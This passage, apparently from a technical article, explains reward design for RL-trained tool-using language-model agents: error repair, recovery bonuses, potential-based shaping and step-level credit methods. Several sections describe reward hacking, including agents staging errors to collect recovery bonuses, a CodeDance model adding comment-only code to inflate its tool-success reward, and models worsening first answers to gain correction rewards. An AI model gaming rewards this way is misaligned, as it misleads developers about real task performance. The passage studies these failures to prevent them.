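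The training record is somewhat better evidence for tolerating errors. The share of code that ran without errors rose for the first 100 steps and then declined steadily, while the model's accuracy kept improving. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was revising its code more often as it gained more chances to run it.

### Errors in longer tasks

Office work involves a wider range of tools than mathematics. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that use 32 applications, including email, spreadsheets and online shops. The tasks take around 20 turns on average. When a call fails, the agent sees the error and can carry on. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 2025 models tested, completed 38.6% of tasks.

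For most models, traces with tool errors succeeded less often than traces without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. But across models, Li, Zhao and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often a model's calls failed during execution and how many tasks it completed. They suggest that error messages may help a model learn how a tool works. Calling tools that don't exist was a worse sign, and the leading models rarely did it.

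Neither this study nor the figures from Bai and colleagues can show whether errors cause failure, because hard tasks can produce both, as in ToRL's data. Even if errors made no difference to an agent's success, they would still be more common in failed runs if the agent made more of them on hard tasks.

| | With an error: attempts | With an error: successes | Without: attempts | Without: successes |
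|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Hard tasks | 60 | 18 (30%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| All tasks | 80 | 36 (45%) | 120 | 84 (70%) |

Errors appear to lower the success rate from 70% to 45%, although they have no effect on either kind of task. Long attempts add to the problem because they give the agent more chances both to make an error and to fail for some other reason.

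In one of the benchmark's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the best of ten versions of a model and upload it. The evaluation code contained deliberate syntax errors, and several tests failed when the agent ran it. The agent still identified the right version. It failed the task because it forgot to upload some images, not because of the earlier errors.

In another case, DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't get past the obstacle. It had to update some web pages, but its tool couldn't make changes. It tried several times and never used the access token it had been given to make the changes another way. It found the right information but left the pages unchanged. A scorer who only counted errors would treat the two traces alike.

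The lack of a correlation between errors and success across models doesn't prove that errors are harmless, either. A strong model may make more errors because it explores more, and succeed because it is strong. Similarly, the 39.4% of correct responses with failed code aren't compared with what would have happened if the code had run.

A better test would be to copy an attempt just before a call and continue it many times, with the call failing in some copies and working in others. The difference in success rates would measure how much an error at that point lowers the chance of success. This is easy to do in a simulator. A harmless probe should be compared with the agent's best alternative to it, because an agent that doesn't know the format may not be able to make a call that works.

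### Whether outcome rewards teach repair

An agent that ignores its own errors during training might still be learning to fix them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested this by putting Qwen3-4B in identical situations before and after GRPO training with a reward for the final result. They used FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT, a programming task in which the agent submits a program, reads the test results and revises it.

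In each situation, they sampled 16 next actions from both versions and compared the average quality. For the puzzle, a program calculated how good each move was. For programming, they measured the share of tests the submitted code passed.

| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Situations after an error where it acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
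| Success from an error, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from an error, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The first two rows are the most informative. The trained model had an advantage after errors and late in long attempts, but not in ordinary situations, where a model that had improved at everything would also have done better. The success rates in the last two rows are less informative on their own, because the trained model also completes more tasks from the start.

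During training on the programming task, the reward for the final result rose by 0.331, while the average quality of individual steps fell slightly, by 0.097. This roughly matches the calculation about weakening pressure. It partly supports the criticism of outcome-only rewards, but it also shows that the reward taught the agent to recover, which is useful.

The errors in this experiment only resemble failed tool calls. In FrozenLake, an error is a random move that takes the agent further from its goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model damages the program so that it passes fewer tests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues describe both as stand-ins for real errors. DeepCoder-MT is closer to a failed tool call because the agent sees which tests fail and has to respond, as the refund agent does when it gets a message about the order format. Neither version tests how an agent responds to its own typical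 mistakes, which may be harder for it to notice.

Evidence from image tools is less encouraging. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two models to answer questions about images with a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture. Again, only the final answer earned a reward. They tested each model with and without the tool at 21 points in training, and divided the tool's effect into two parts:

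effect of the tool = wrong answers it corrected − right answers it spoiled

Both terms are shares of all questions, and each includes answers that changed because the tool was available, even if the model didn't use it. The second term fell steadily as the models trained. The first rose early and then levelled off for one model, and declined for the other. The models were also getting better without the tool, which left fewer and harder mistakes to correct. But among questions that a model still couldn't answer unaided, Ma and colleagues found little improvement in its ability to answer them with the tool.

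A manual review of 199 persistent failures from one model found that it had made no tool call in 100 of them, though it should have in 82 of those. In the other 99, it had cropped the image and still answered wrongly. It chose the wrong area in 52 cases and misread the right area in 37. In the remaining ten, the enlarged detail was still too hard to make out.

Correction here means using the tool to get an answer right that was wrong without it, so the study doesn't measure the repair of failed calls. It is still relevant because a badly chosen crop produces no error message. The tool returns a clear picture of the wrong thing, and the model has to notice the mistake itself, whereas in the programming task failing tests reveal it. One reading of the two studies is that outcome rewards teach an agent to respond to errors its tools reveal, but do less to help it find errors its tools don't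 reveal. However, the tasks and models differ in many other ways, and neither study tested this directly.

That would be a drawback for a shop. Training would help with the rejected order number, where the agent already has an error message to guide it, but might do little about the 400-dollar refund.

### Making each step cost something

A developer can discourage errors without counting them by deducting points for every tool call. With a deduction of 0.05 per call, the clean trace scores 0.90, the repaired trace 0.85 and the guessing trace 0.75. Errors lower the score only because they lead to extra calls, so the scorer doesn't need to identify failed calls or decide who caused them.

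A limit on the number of steps has a similar effect, since steps spent on errors may leave too few for the task. For example, Shang and colleagues normally treated responses that exceeded a length limit as failures. When they left those responses out of training instead, overlong responses became more common. They suspect that many contained repetitive text, which training no longer penalized.

A generous turn limit, on the other hand, lets an agent depend on later attempts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues gave models trained with GRPO only a quarter of the usual number of turns, and the benefit of training disappeared or reversed on all four tasks. Impossible tasks can't fully explain this, because in the programming task the agent can in principle submit a correct program on its first turn. The other training methods did better in some cases. On FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B still succeeded more often after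 training with GiGPO (38.4%) or PPO (38.5%) than before training (30.3%).

BudgetMix addresses this by varying the turn limit during training. For each task, the program picks a limit between 10% and 100% of the maximum, in steps of 10%, and tells the agent how many turns it has left. An agent that runs out of turns before finishing earns 0. The following results show how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded for Qwen3-4B with GRPO.

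| Task | Turns allowed in the test | Before training | Fixed limit | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| | 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| | 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL | 25% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| | 100% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 25% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
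| | 100% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

Varying the turn limit restored the benefit of training when agents had few turns and did not reduce it when they had many. In the programming task, the quality of individual steps also held steady or improved slightly, instead of declining. Agents trained this way seem to have learned to take more care with each step while keeping most of what they had learned about long tasks.

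A random turn limit resembles a penalty per step. If the maximum is ten turns, and every limit from one to ten is equally likely, an attempt that needs n turns fits within the limit with probability (11 − n)/10. At one turn per call, the clean refund would earn 0.9 on average, the repaired one 0.8 and the guessing one 0.6. Each extra call lowers the average by a tenth of the reward for success. But the agent knows the limit in advance, so, unlike with a fixed penalty, it can probe when it has turns to spare and copy the order number carefully when it doesn't.

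Within a single group of attempts, the effect is less gradual because all the attempts share one turn limit. With a limit of five or more, the clean, repaired and guessing agents would all earn 1, and GRPO would not distinguish between them. With a limit of three or four, only the guessing agent would run out of turns. With a limit of two, the repaired attempt would also fail, and training would discourage the repair as well as the original mistake.

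Like a penalty on extra calls, any other penalty or limit discourages useful checks. If a refund times out and the agent has only two calls left, it may well resend the refund without checking whether the first one went through.

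## Paying a bonus for recovery

Unlike penalties and turn limits, which discourage errors, a recovery bonus directly rewards the agent for fixing them. It adds a fixed amount to the reward whenever the agent repairs a failed call. In the refund shop, an agent that looks up 1043, reads the error message and then looks up A-1043 would earn the bonus even if it then refunded the wrong amount.

A recovery bonus is appealing because repairs are useful but rare early in training, and GRPO can reinforce only what the agent actually does. If an agent fixes 5% of its failed calls, and each of eight attempts at a task contains one failed call, the chance that the group contains any repair is 34%. Some repaired attempts then fail for other reasons, as trace 5 does, and an outcome-only reward treats those repairs as part of a failure.

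Rewarding results can also teach a model not to correct itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini models answer each problem twice, with a reminder in between that the first answer might contain an error. When they rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model soon stopped changing its answer. They point out that a model can do equally well on its training problems by learning to correct itself or by giving its best answer first and not changing it.

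### Staged errors

Suppose a failed call subtracts 0.1 from the agent's score and its repair adds 0.2, so each error-and-repair pair adds 0.1. The agent could look up 1043 and then A-1043, repeat this nine more times, and score 1, as much as for completing the task, without refunding anything. If it then refunded the 40 dollars, it would score 2, twice as much as the agent in the clean trace.

Training can produce staged mistakes even if the agent never plans them. Suppose all eight attempts in a group succeed, but in one of them the agent accidentally mistypes the order number and then fixes it. That attempt earns 1.1 and the others earn 1. GRPO then produces the advantages from the dropped-connection example with the signs reversed, so the attempt with the mistake gets about +2.47. Training makes that whole trace more probable, including the wrong order number, and over many groups the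 agent can learn to make such mistakes regularly.

To prevent this, an error and its repair must not pay more than never having made the error. Let c be the cost of a failed call and b the bonus for repairing it. The pair adds b − c to the reward, and a call that works the first time adds nothing, so the condition is

b ≤ c

If every call also costs t, a repaired slip needs one extra call, and the limit rises to c + t.

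A bonus smaller than c causes a different problem under GRPO. In the same group of eight, the repaired attempt would be at the same disadvantage as the one with the dropped connection, and training would discourage the repair as well as the original mistake. Only b = c leaves the group's scores unchanged, because the bonus then cancels the penalty. With that setting, the rule penalises only failed calls that the agent never fixes.

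If the penalty for a failed call equals the recovery bonus b, the agent still has a reason to repair the call, since it gets b back. But the developer can't make the bonus large without making the penalty equally large. If both are 0.5 and the agent fixes 30% of its failed calls, each failure lowers its reward by 0.35 on average. Early in training, when few repairs succeed, the agent faces almost the full penalty and may learn to avoid its tools.

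The scorer also has to penalize every kind of error whose repair it rewards. Suppose a program subtracts 0.1 for each error message, while a model acting as judge adds 0.1 for each correction. An agent could look up the customer's previous order, which produces no error message, and then gain 0.1 for switching to the right one. The same problem arises if the scorer doesn't penalize rate-limit errors but rewards the agent for recovering from them. The agent can then send calls too quickly, wait, and earn the bonus.

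### Bonuses that cancel out

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. A loop brings the bicycle back to where it started, so it can increase the total reward only if the agent gains more reward by moving closer than it loses by moving away. Making an error on purpose and then fixing it is the same kind of loop, because the fix returns the agent to where it was before the error.

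Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. Their rule uses the state, which is everything that affects what can happen next. For the refund agent, that means the conversation so far and the shop's records. The developer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

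γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding this reward leaves the best policy (the best way of choosing actions) unchanged, whatever potential the developer picks. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy, unless the developer knows more about the task.

The proof rests on a sum that cancels. Over an attempt with T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

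[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in the middle cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't influence that because it depends on the state before the first action.

For the refund shop, the potential is 0.3 before the agent has the order and 0.6 afterwards. A failed lookup lowers it by 0.2 until the agent repairs the failure. The potential drops to zero when the attempt ends. With γ = 1, the five traces earn the following extra rewards.

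| Trace | Extra reward for each call | When the attempt ends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean | +0.3, 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 2. Repaired | −0.2, +0.5, 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 3. Guessing | −0.2, 0, 0, +0.5, 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 4. Stuck | −0.2, 0, 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 5. Repaired, then failed | −0.2, +0.5, 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Of the 0.5 that the repair earns, 0.2 restores what the agent lost on the failed lookup, and the other 0.3 is what the clean agent earned for finding the order. If an agent that already has the order deliberately fails another lookup and repairs it, it loses 0.2 and gets 0.2 back.

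The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no later step subtracts what the last one added. Without the condition, an agent that found the order and then gave up would keep the 0.3 it earned for finding it.

The requirement that the potential end at zero also rules out an ordinary recovery bonus. Because the state includes the trace so far, "0.1 times the number of repairs" is a valid potential, and it rises by exactly the 0.1 that the agent gains from each staged failure and repair. To meet the requirement, the scorer would have to subtract the whole bonus at the end. Some researchers accept the risk of a nonzero final potential. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately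 leaves it above zero, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed.

The discount factor can also cause trouble. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that individual steps around a loop can still earn positive amounts. For example, if the potential is −0.2 while an error remains unrepaired and γ = 0.9, each further call that leaves the error in place earns 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.2 = 0.02. This does no harm in the discounted sum, because the delay makes the eventual repair worth 0.02 less. But a scorer that uses γ in the formula and then adds up the rewards without discounting them would reward the agent for leaving the error unrepaired.

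Because of the cancelling sum, this kind of bonus has no effect on GRPO, good or bad, when the training program compares whole traces. All attempts at one task start from the same state, so each receives the same total, −0.3 in the example. The five rewards change from 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 to 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, −0.3, −0.3, but the advantages stay the same.

The extra rewards matter only if the program credits each step separately. Suppose each call gets the final reward plus all the extra rewards from that call onwards. Those extra rewards add up to minus the potential of the state in which the agent made the call. In trace 5, the mistyped lookup then gets −0.3, the repair −0.1 and the 400-dollar refund −0.6. All three count against the agent, but the refund counts most and the repair least, which is fairer than blaming them equally. How fair the division is depends on the potential. A natural choice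 is an estimate of the agent's chance of success from each state.

### Rewarding a better second answer

Kumar and colleagues did pay for improvement, and paid a lot. Their method, SCoRe, adds a bonus to the reward for the second answer:

α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α was 10 in their experiments. Correcting a wrong answer earns 10 extra, and spoiling a right one costs 10. If a scorer added everything up and gave the whole trace the total, the reward would be

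r₁ + r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁) = 11r₂ − 9r₁

| First answer | Second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

A correct first answer has a weight of −9, so a model that could answer correctly would score highest by getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. In general the weight is 1 − α, which is negative when α is above 1. An α above 1 violates the earlier condition b ≤ c, since a wrong first answer loses 1 and correcting it gains α.

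SCoRe avoids this by crediting each answer only with its own reward, so the first answer gets r₁ and none of the bonus. When the model writes its second answer, r₁ is already fixed, so the model can increase the bonus only by getting that answer right.

Kumar and colleagues also protect the first answer by training in two stages. In the first stage, they reward only the second answer and add a penalty that keeps first answers close to those of the original model. Otherwise, the model might learn to leave its first answer unchanged. In the second stage, they reward both answers and add the bonus.

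First answers don't seem to have got worse. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right at the first attempt before training and 60.0% after SCoRe training, with or without the bonus. The bonus raised second-answer accuracy from 62.6% to 64.4%, a difference of nine problems. On HumanEval, a programming test, Gemini 1.0 Pro's first-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%, while its second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

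In mathematics, asking the model to reconsider lowered its accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of that 15.6-point change, 14.4 points came from the model spoiling fewer correct answers and only 1.2 from its fixing more wrong ones. In programming, fixing more wrong answers accounted for 7.3 of the 9.2 points gained. If a recovery bonus also penalizes turning correct answers into wrong ones, much of its benefit may therefore come from the penalty.

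Kumar and colleagues also tried passing later rewards back to the first answer, with a discount factor of 0.8 and α = 1. The model still learned not to correct itself. This experiment doesn't test whether a large bonus leads to staged errors, because the weight on a correct first answer was still positive, at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With α = 10, it would have been 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7.

The protection seems to carry over to other models. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe, again with α = 10. Average first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. Gemma reached about 37% with the other training methods they tried. SCoRe may have fallen short of that because it holds first answers near the original model's for half of the training.

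It is harder to stop a tool-using agent from gaming a recovery bonus than a model that answers twice. SCoRe allows one correction per problem, whereas an agent can make as many failed calls as its turn limit permits. Ordinary GRPO also assigns the total reward for the whole trace to every token, which SCoRe avoids.

### Gaming a reward for each event

Models learn to produce whatever event is rewarded. In *CodeDance*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images by writing and running code. In one experiment, they used an existing type of reward that gives credit for each successful run of code. The model answered one counting question correctly, then added code containing only a comment that said the question needed no code. The log recorded a tool success rate of 100%.

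The reward also made the model take more turns without improving its average score. With rewards for accuracy and format alone, the model averaged 66.8% over seven benchmarks and took 1.42 turns per question. When Song and colleagues added the reward for successful runs, it averaged 65.6% and took 2.26 turns.

Their replacement formula rewards the share of calls that work, rather than the number, and scales the reward by difficulty. The reward is largest when most attempts at a question fail, and becomes a penalty when more than about 85% succeed. Average accuracy rose to 68.1%. However, code that contains only a comment still runs without errors, so on a hard question the formula would reward it like any other working code.

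A repaired error is almost as easy to fake as a successful run. The model could deliberately leave out a closing bracket, read the error and add the bracket. A scorer that checked only for a failed call, a relevant change and a working call would count this as a repair.

Abbasloo and Cheng report a closer case, in which a model answers a question, argues against its own answer, judges that argument and answers again. They warn that a model can exploit a reward for correcting a flawed first answer by making that first answer worse, which they say they have observed in their own code. They therefore check that first-answer accuracy doesn't fall during training.

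Their published reward also gives the model nothing to gain from the trick. It gives 1 point for a correct first answer, 0.4 for judging the argument correctly and 1 for a correct final answer. The points for a correct final answer rise to 2 if both the first answer and the one proposed in the argument were wrong. A model that is right throughout scores 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4. A model that starts wrong, rejects a wrong alternative and then finds the right answer scores 0 + 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. The extra point for recovery equals the point lost on the first answer, as the condition b = c requires. Under this reward, first-answer accuracy rose to 55.6% for Qwen and 36.9% for Gemma.

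That case involves wrong answers, not failed tool calls. None of the studies discussed here documents an agent staging tool errors to collect a recovery bonus. The arithmetic shows that an agent can earn more reward by staging errors when there is such a bonus, and CodeDance shows that a model can find a similar loophole, but how quickly an agent would learn to do this is unknown.

### Paying only when the answer is right

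A common remedy for this kind of gaming is to reward good behaviour only in attempts that succeed. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a self-published book, describes a search agent whose training needed this remedy. The agent earned points for a correct answer and for using words from the passages it had found, and lost points for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. The points for wording and searches counted even when the answer was wrong. Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%, although the training score rose.

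Verma then multiplied everything except the points for correctness by a gate:

F × σ(F)

F measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0.5 to 0.73 over that range. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma prefers this to an all-or-nothing gate because an almost correct answer still earns something for good behaviour, and reports that the gaming stopped.

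The next table shows a test of the simpler, all-or-nothing gate on the refund shop. The penalty for a failed call is 0.1, and the bonus for a repair is 0.2 in the first two columns and 0.1 in the last. The guessing agent's three failures count as one repaired lookup, and the gate applies to both the bonus and the penalty.

| Trace | Bonus of 0.2 | Bonus of 0.2, gated | Bonus of 0.1, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
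| 1. Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Repaired | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 3. Guessing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4. Stuck | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 5. Repaired, then failed | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten staged errors, no refund | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten staged errors, then the right refund | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The gate stops an agent from staging errors instead of doing its job, but an agent that stages ten errors and then issues the right refund still gets twice the reward of one that issues it without errors. Verma's smooth gate would only reduce that reward from 2 to 1.73. CodeDance provides a real example of this weakness. Its model answered correctly and still exploited a reward that was already conditional on a correct answer.

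Gating also removes much of the reason for having a bonus. The bonus was partly meant to credit repairs in failed attempts, but the agent in trace 5 gets nothing for its repair. Verma warns that if almost no answers are correct, the gate stays shut and the agent can't learn from the extra rewards. This is most likely early in training, when repairs are rare and a bonus would be most useful. On easy tasks the gate is nearly always open, so a competent agent can make errors on purpose and fix them for the bonus at little risk.

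Allowing at most one bonus per attempt would limit the gain from a staged error to 0.1 in this example. But under GRPO, even that difference can give a repaired slip a large advantage over a group of clean successes. Setting the bonus equal to the penalty removes the gain, with or without a gate, but the clean and staged traces then both score 1. Deducting a small amount for each call would separate them, but it would also discourage useful checks.

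Developers can also supply the errors themselves by starting each training attempt from a trace that already contains a failed call, as with the prepared examples in Tool-Reflection-Bench. The agent can then earn a reward for the repair without having caused the failure. The scorer has to reward only that repair, not fixes for any new errors the agent makes.

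## Crediting the mistake and the repair separately

A recovery bonus pays the same for every repair, however much or little the repair helped. A scorer could instead give each step a credit equal to the change it makes in the chance of success:

credit = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

The chance of success at a given point is the share of attempts that would end well if the same agent continued from there many times. The chances below are made-up examples for traces 2 and 5.

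| Step | Trace 2: chance | Trace 2: credit | Trace 5: chance | Trace 5: credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | 0.70 | | 0.70 | |
| Looks up 1043 and gets the format error | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Looks up A-1043 | 0.85 | +0.20 | 0.85 | +0.20 |
| Issues the refund | 1 | +0.15 | 0 | −0.85 |

The repair earns +0.20 in both traces. In trace 5, the 400-dollar refund gets nearly all the blame. An agent gains nothing by mistyping the number on purpose and then fixing it, because the penalty for the mistake cancels the credit for the repair, as with the shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues.

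A failed call can also earn positive credit. Suppose the shop doesn't document its order format, and the agent often gives up and tells the customer to phone instead, so its chance of success is 0.50. The agent looks up 1043 and the call fails, but the error message gives the format. The chance of success rises to 0.65, so the failed call earns +0.15.

Bad luck still affects the credit for a single call. If the connection drops during a correct lookup, the chance of success might fall from 0.70 to 0.68, giving the lookup a credit of −0.02. But the same lookup gets positive credit whenever the connection holds, so on average training still reinforces it.

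This credit, like an outcome-only reward, does little to discourage the agent from looking up B-1043 in the guessing trace, unless exposing a stranger's order counts as a failure.

### How a wrong answer discourages a good repair

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines what happens when every step in a trace shares one advantage. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems by running code, using a multi-turn version of GRPO. Accuracy on validation problems reached 38.95% at step 200, then fell to 26.64% by step 500, below the paper's 35% reference for a model without tools. The model kept using tools in about 70% of its attempts, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69% in the first 200 steps to 48% after that.

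This version of GRPO counts each trace's reward once per turn when it calculates the mean and standard deviation. If the correct traces in a group contain M₊ turns and the wrong ones M₋, then with rewards of 1 and 0 the advantages are

correct trace: +√(M₋ / M₊)

wrong trace: −√(M₊ / M₋)

Suppose each call and each closing message to the customer in the five refund traces takes one turn. The three successful traces have 13 turns and the two failures have 8, so the advantages are about +0.78 for the successes and −1.27 for the failures. The same correct lookup of A-1043 therefore gets +0.78 in trace 2 and −1.27 in trace 5.

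The same arithmetic shows when training discourages tool calls as a whole. Adding up the advantages of all the tokens that form tool calls gives

total credit on tool calls = (M × σ / N) × (m₊ − m₋)

where M is the number of turns in the group, N is the number of tokens the model wrote, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The averages m₊ and m₋ are the numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and wrong traces. M, σ and N are all positive, so the total is negative exactly when wrong traces contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones. This can happen even if most attempts succeed.

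For example, if every call in the refund group takes 20 tokens, the successful traces average 15.4 tool-call tokens per turn and the failures 15.0, so the total is just above zero. If the stuck agent sends its useless lookup twice more in that one trace, the failures average 16.0 tokens per turn. The total then turns negative, and the net effect across the whole group is to discourage tool calls.

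In the training run, the total was negative in 404 of 500 batches. The average gap between wrong and correct traces also widened from 24 tool-call tokens per turn in the first 200 steps to 122 afterwards.

Much of this came from the training program averaging over tokens, which gives long traces more weight. Recalculating the totals with equal weight for each trace changed 368 of the 500 batches from negative to positive. Equal weighting looks like a simple remedy for the overall bias against tools, but it wouldn't help the repair in trace 5, which would still share the advantage of a failed trace.

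The models were more likely to make another call after a failed call than after a successful one, and attempts whose first call failed went on longer. On the MATH benchmark, all four models tested retried more often in wrong traces than in correct ones, so agents practise responding to errors mostly in traces that training discourages.

The formula shows how the total becomes negative, but it doesn't prove that the negative total caused accuracy to fall. The better evidence is that accuracy improved when the researchers corrected the credit.

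### Three corrections that leave the mistake and the repair together

Their method, TACA, adds three corrections to training.

- Advantage Projection takes the average advantage of all tool-call tokens in a group. If it is negative, the program adds the same amount to every one of those tokens to bring the average up to zero.
- Decision Contrast compares attempts that used a tool with attempts at the same problem that didn't. If the attempts with tools earned more, the program raises the advantage of the tokens that open a tool call and lowers that of the tokens that open a direct answer. If they earned less, it does the opposite.
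- Supervised Replay stores tool calls from traces with correct answers, together with everything that came before each call. The model then practises writing those calls again in the same situations.

None of the three separates a mistake from its repair. In the refund group with the extra retries, Advantage Projection would add only about 0.02 to each tool-call token. The repair in trace 5 and the wrong refund would both go from −1.14 to −1.12. Decision Contrast treats the opening of every call the same way, whether the call fails or works.

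Supervised Replay comes closest, because it can store a repair along with the error message that prompted it. But it selects traces by their final answer, so from trace 2 it would store the lookup of 1043 as well as the lookup of A-1043, and from the guessing trace it would store three invented order numbers.

The corrections still helped. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, followed by two other tasks for the smallest Qwen model. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to find and buy a product that fits an instruction.

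| Model or task | GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 28.63% | 33.24% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 39.90% | 43.51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 42.59% | 45.97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 13.61% | 15.17% |
| Programming (unit-test score) | 41.98 | 53.70 |
| WebShop (tasks completed) | 56.8% | 67.2% |

The gains for the two smaller Qwen models are 4.61 and 3.61 points. Removing any one of the three corrections from the 1.5B version lowered its result by 2.66 to 3.03 points, so all three seem to contribute. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* leaves differences between repeated training runs and tests on larger models to future work. GiGPO, which does compare individual steps, completed 65.0% of WebShop tasks, close to TACA's result. The evidence supports correcting a bias against tool calls, but it provides little information about the value of crediting mistakes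 and repairs separately.

### Continuing the attempt from the middle

The most direct way to estimate a step's credit is to compare the success rates of many continuations from just before and just after it. Small changes take many continuations to measure. The scorer would need about 700 from each point to put the −0.05 for looking up 1043 two standard errors from zero. The wrong refund lowers the chance of success from 0.85 to 0, and eight continuations from each point would be enough to show that clearly.

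Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, search only for a large drop. Their method, ELPO, looks for the first irrecoverable step in a failed trace, meaning the first step after which the agent can no longer succeed. It works as follows:

1. The program takes the middle step of the failed trace and keeps everything up to and including it.
2. The agent completes the task several times from there.
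3. If any completion succeeds, the attempt was still recoverable, so the program searches the later half. Otherwise, it searches the earlier half.
4. The program repeats this until one step remains.

In trace 5, the middle step is the repair. Most completions from that step would refund 40 dollars, so the program would move on to the refund and identify it as the irrecoverable step. A trace with 16 steps needs about four of these tests instead of 16.

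To motivate the method, Liang and colleagues took traces from which all 16 sampled completions had failed, corrected one step in each, and sampled new completions. Correcting the first irrecoverable step made far more attempts succeed than correcting an error chosen at random.

The completions also provide credit for the steps before the mistake. Suppose the agent completes the task four times from the repair in trace 5 and succeeds three times. The repair then belongs to five traces, three of them successful. Part of its advantage is the average over those five, and another part comes from comparing alternative continuations from the same point, so its advantage no longer depends only on the original failure.

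GRPO normally limits how much one update can lower the probability of a token. ELPO loosens that limit from the irrecoverable step to the end of the trace, so training can discourage those steps more strongly. This makes sense if nothing after the irrecoverable step could have helped, but the later steps may include competent repairs of other failed calls, and training can then discourage those repairs too.

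The search can also identify the wrong step as the mistake. If the agent still has a 10% chance of success from some point, there is a 43% chance that eight completions from that point will all fail, and the program will then treat the attempt as lost.

Repairs make the search more likely to blame the wrong step. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake at step 4 of 16, which cuts its chance of success to 5%. It finds and fixes the mistake at step 9, which raises the chance to 85%, and then ruins the task at step 14. The search first tests step 8, where eight completions will probably all fail. It then moves to the earlier half and blames step 4, although the agent repaired that mistake. The update could then penalize every later step more heavily, including the repair.

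Extra completions would normally also give a method more data than the methods it is compared with, so Liang and colleagues fix the number of completions per problem and use them on one promising failure at a time. They report that ELPO outperformed the other training methods they tested on mathematics, science questions and programming, with comparable amounts of sampling.

### Measuring progress towards a known answer

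*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids extra completions by measuring how predictable the right answer has become. Its agents research difficult questions by searching and opening pages. During training, the program has the correct answer to each question. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model calculates the probability of that answer given the trace so far.

Let d be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. It measures how far the trace is from making the answer predictable, and falls as the agent finds useful evidence. A tool call that changes d from d_before to d_after earns

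credit = log(d_before / d_after)

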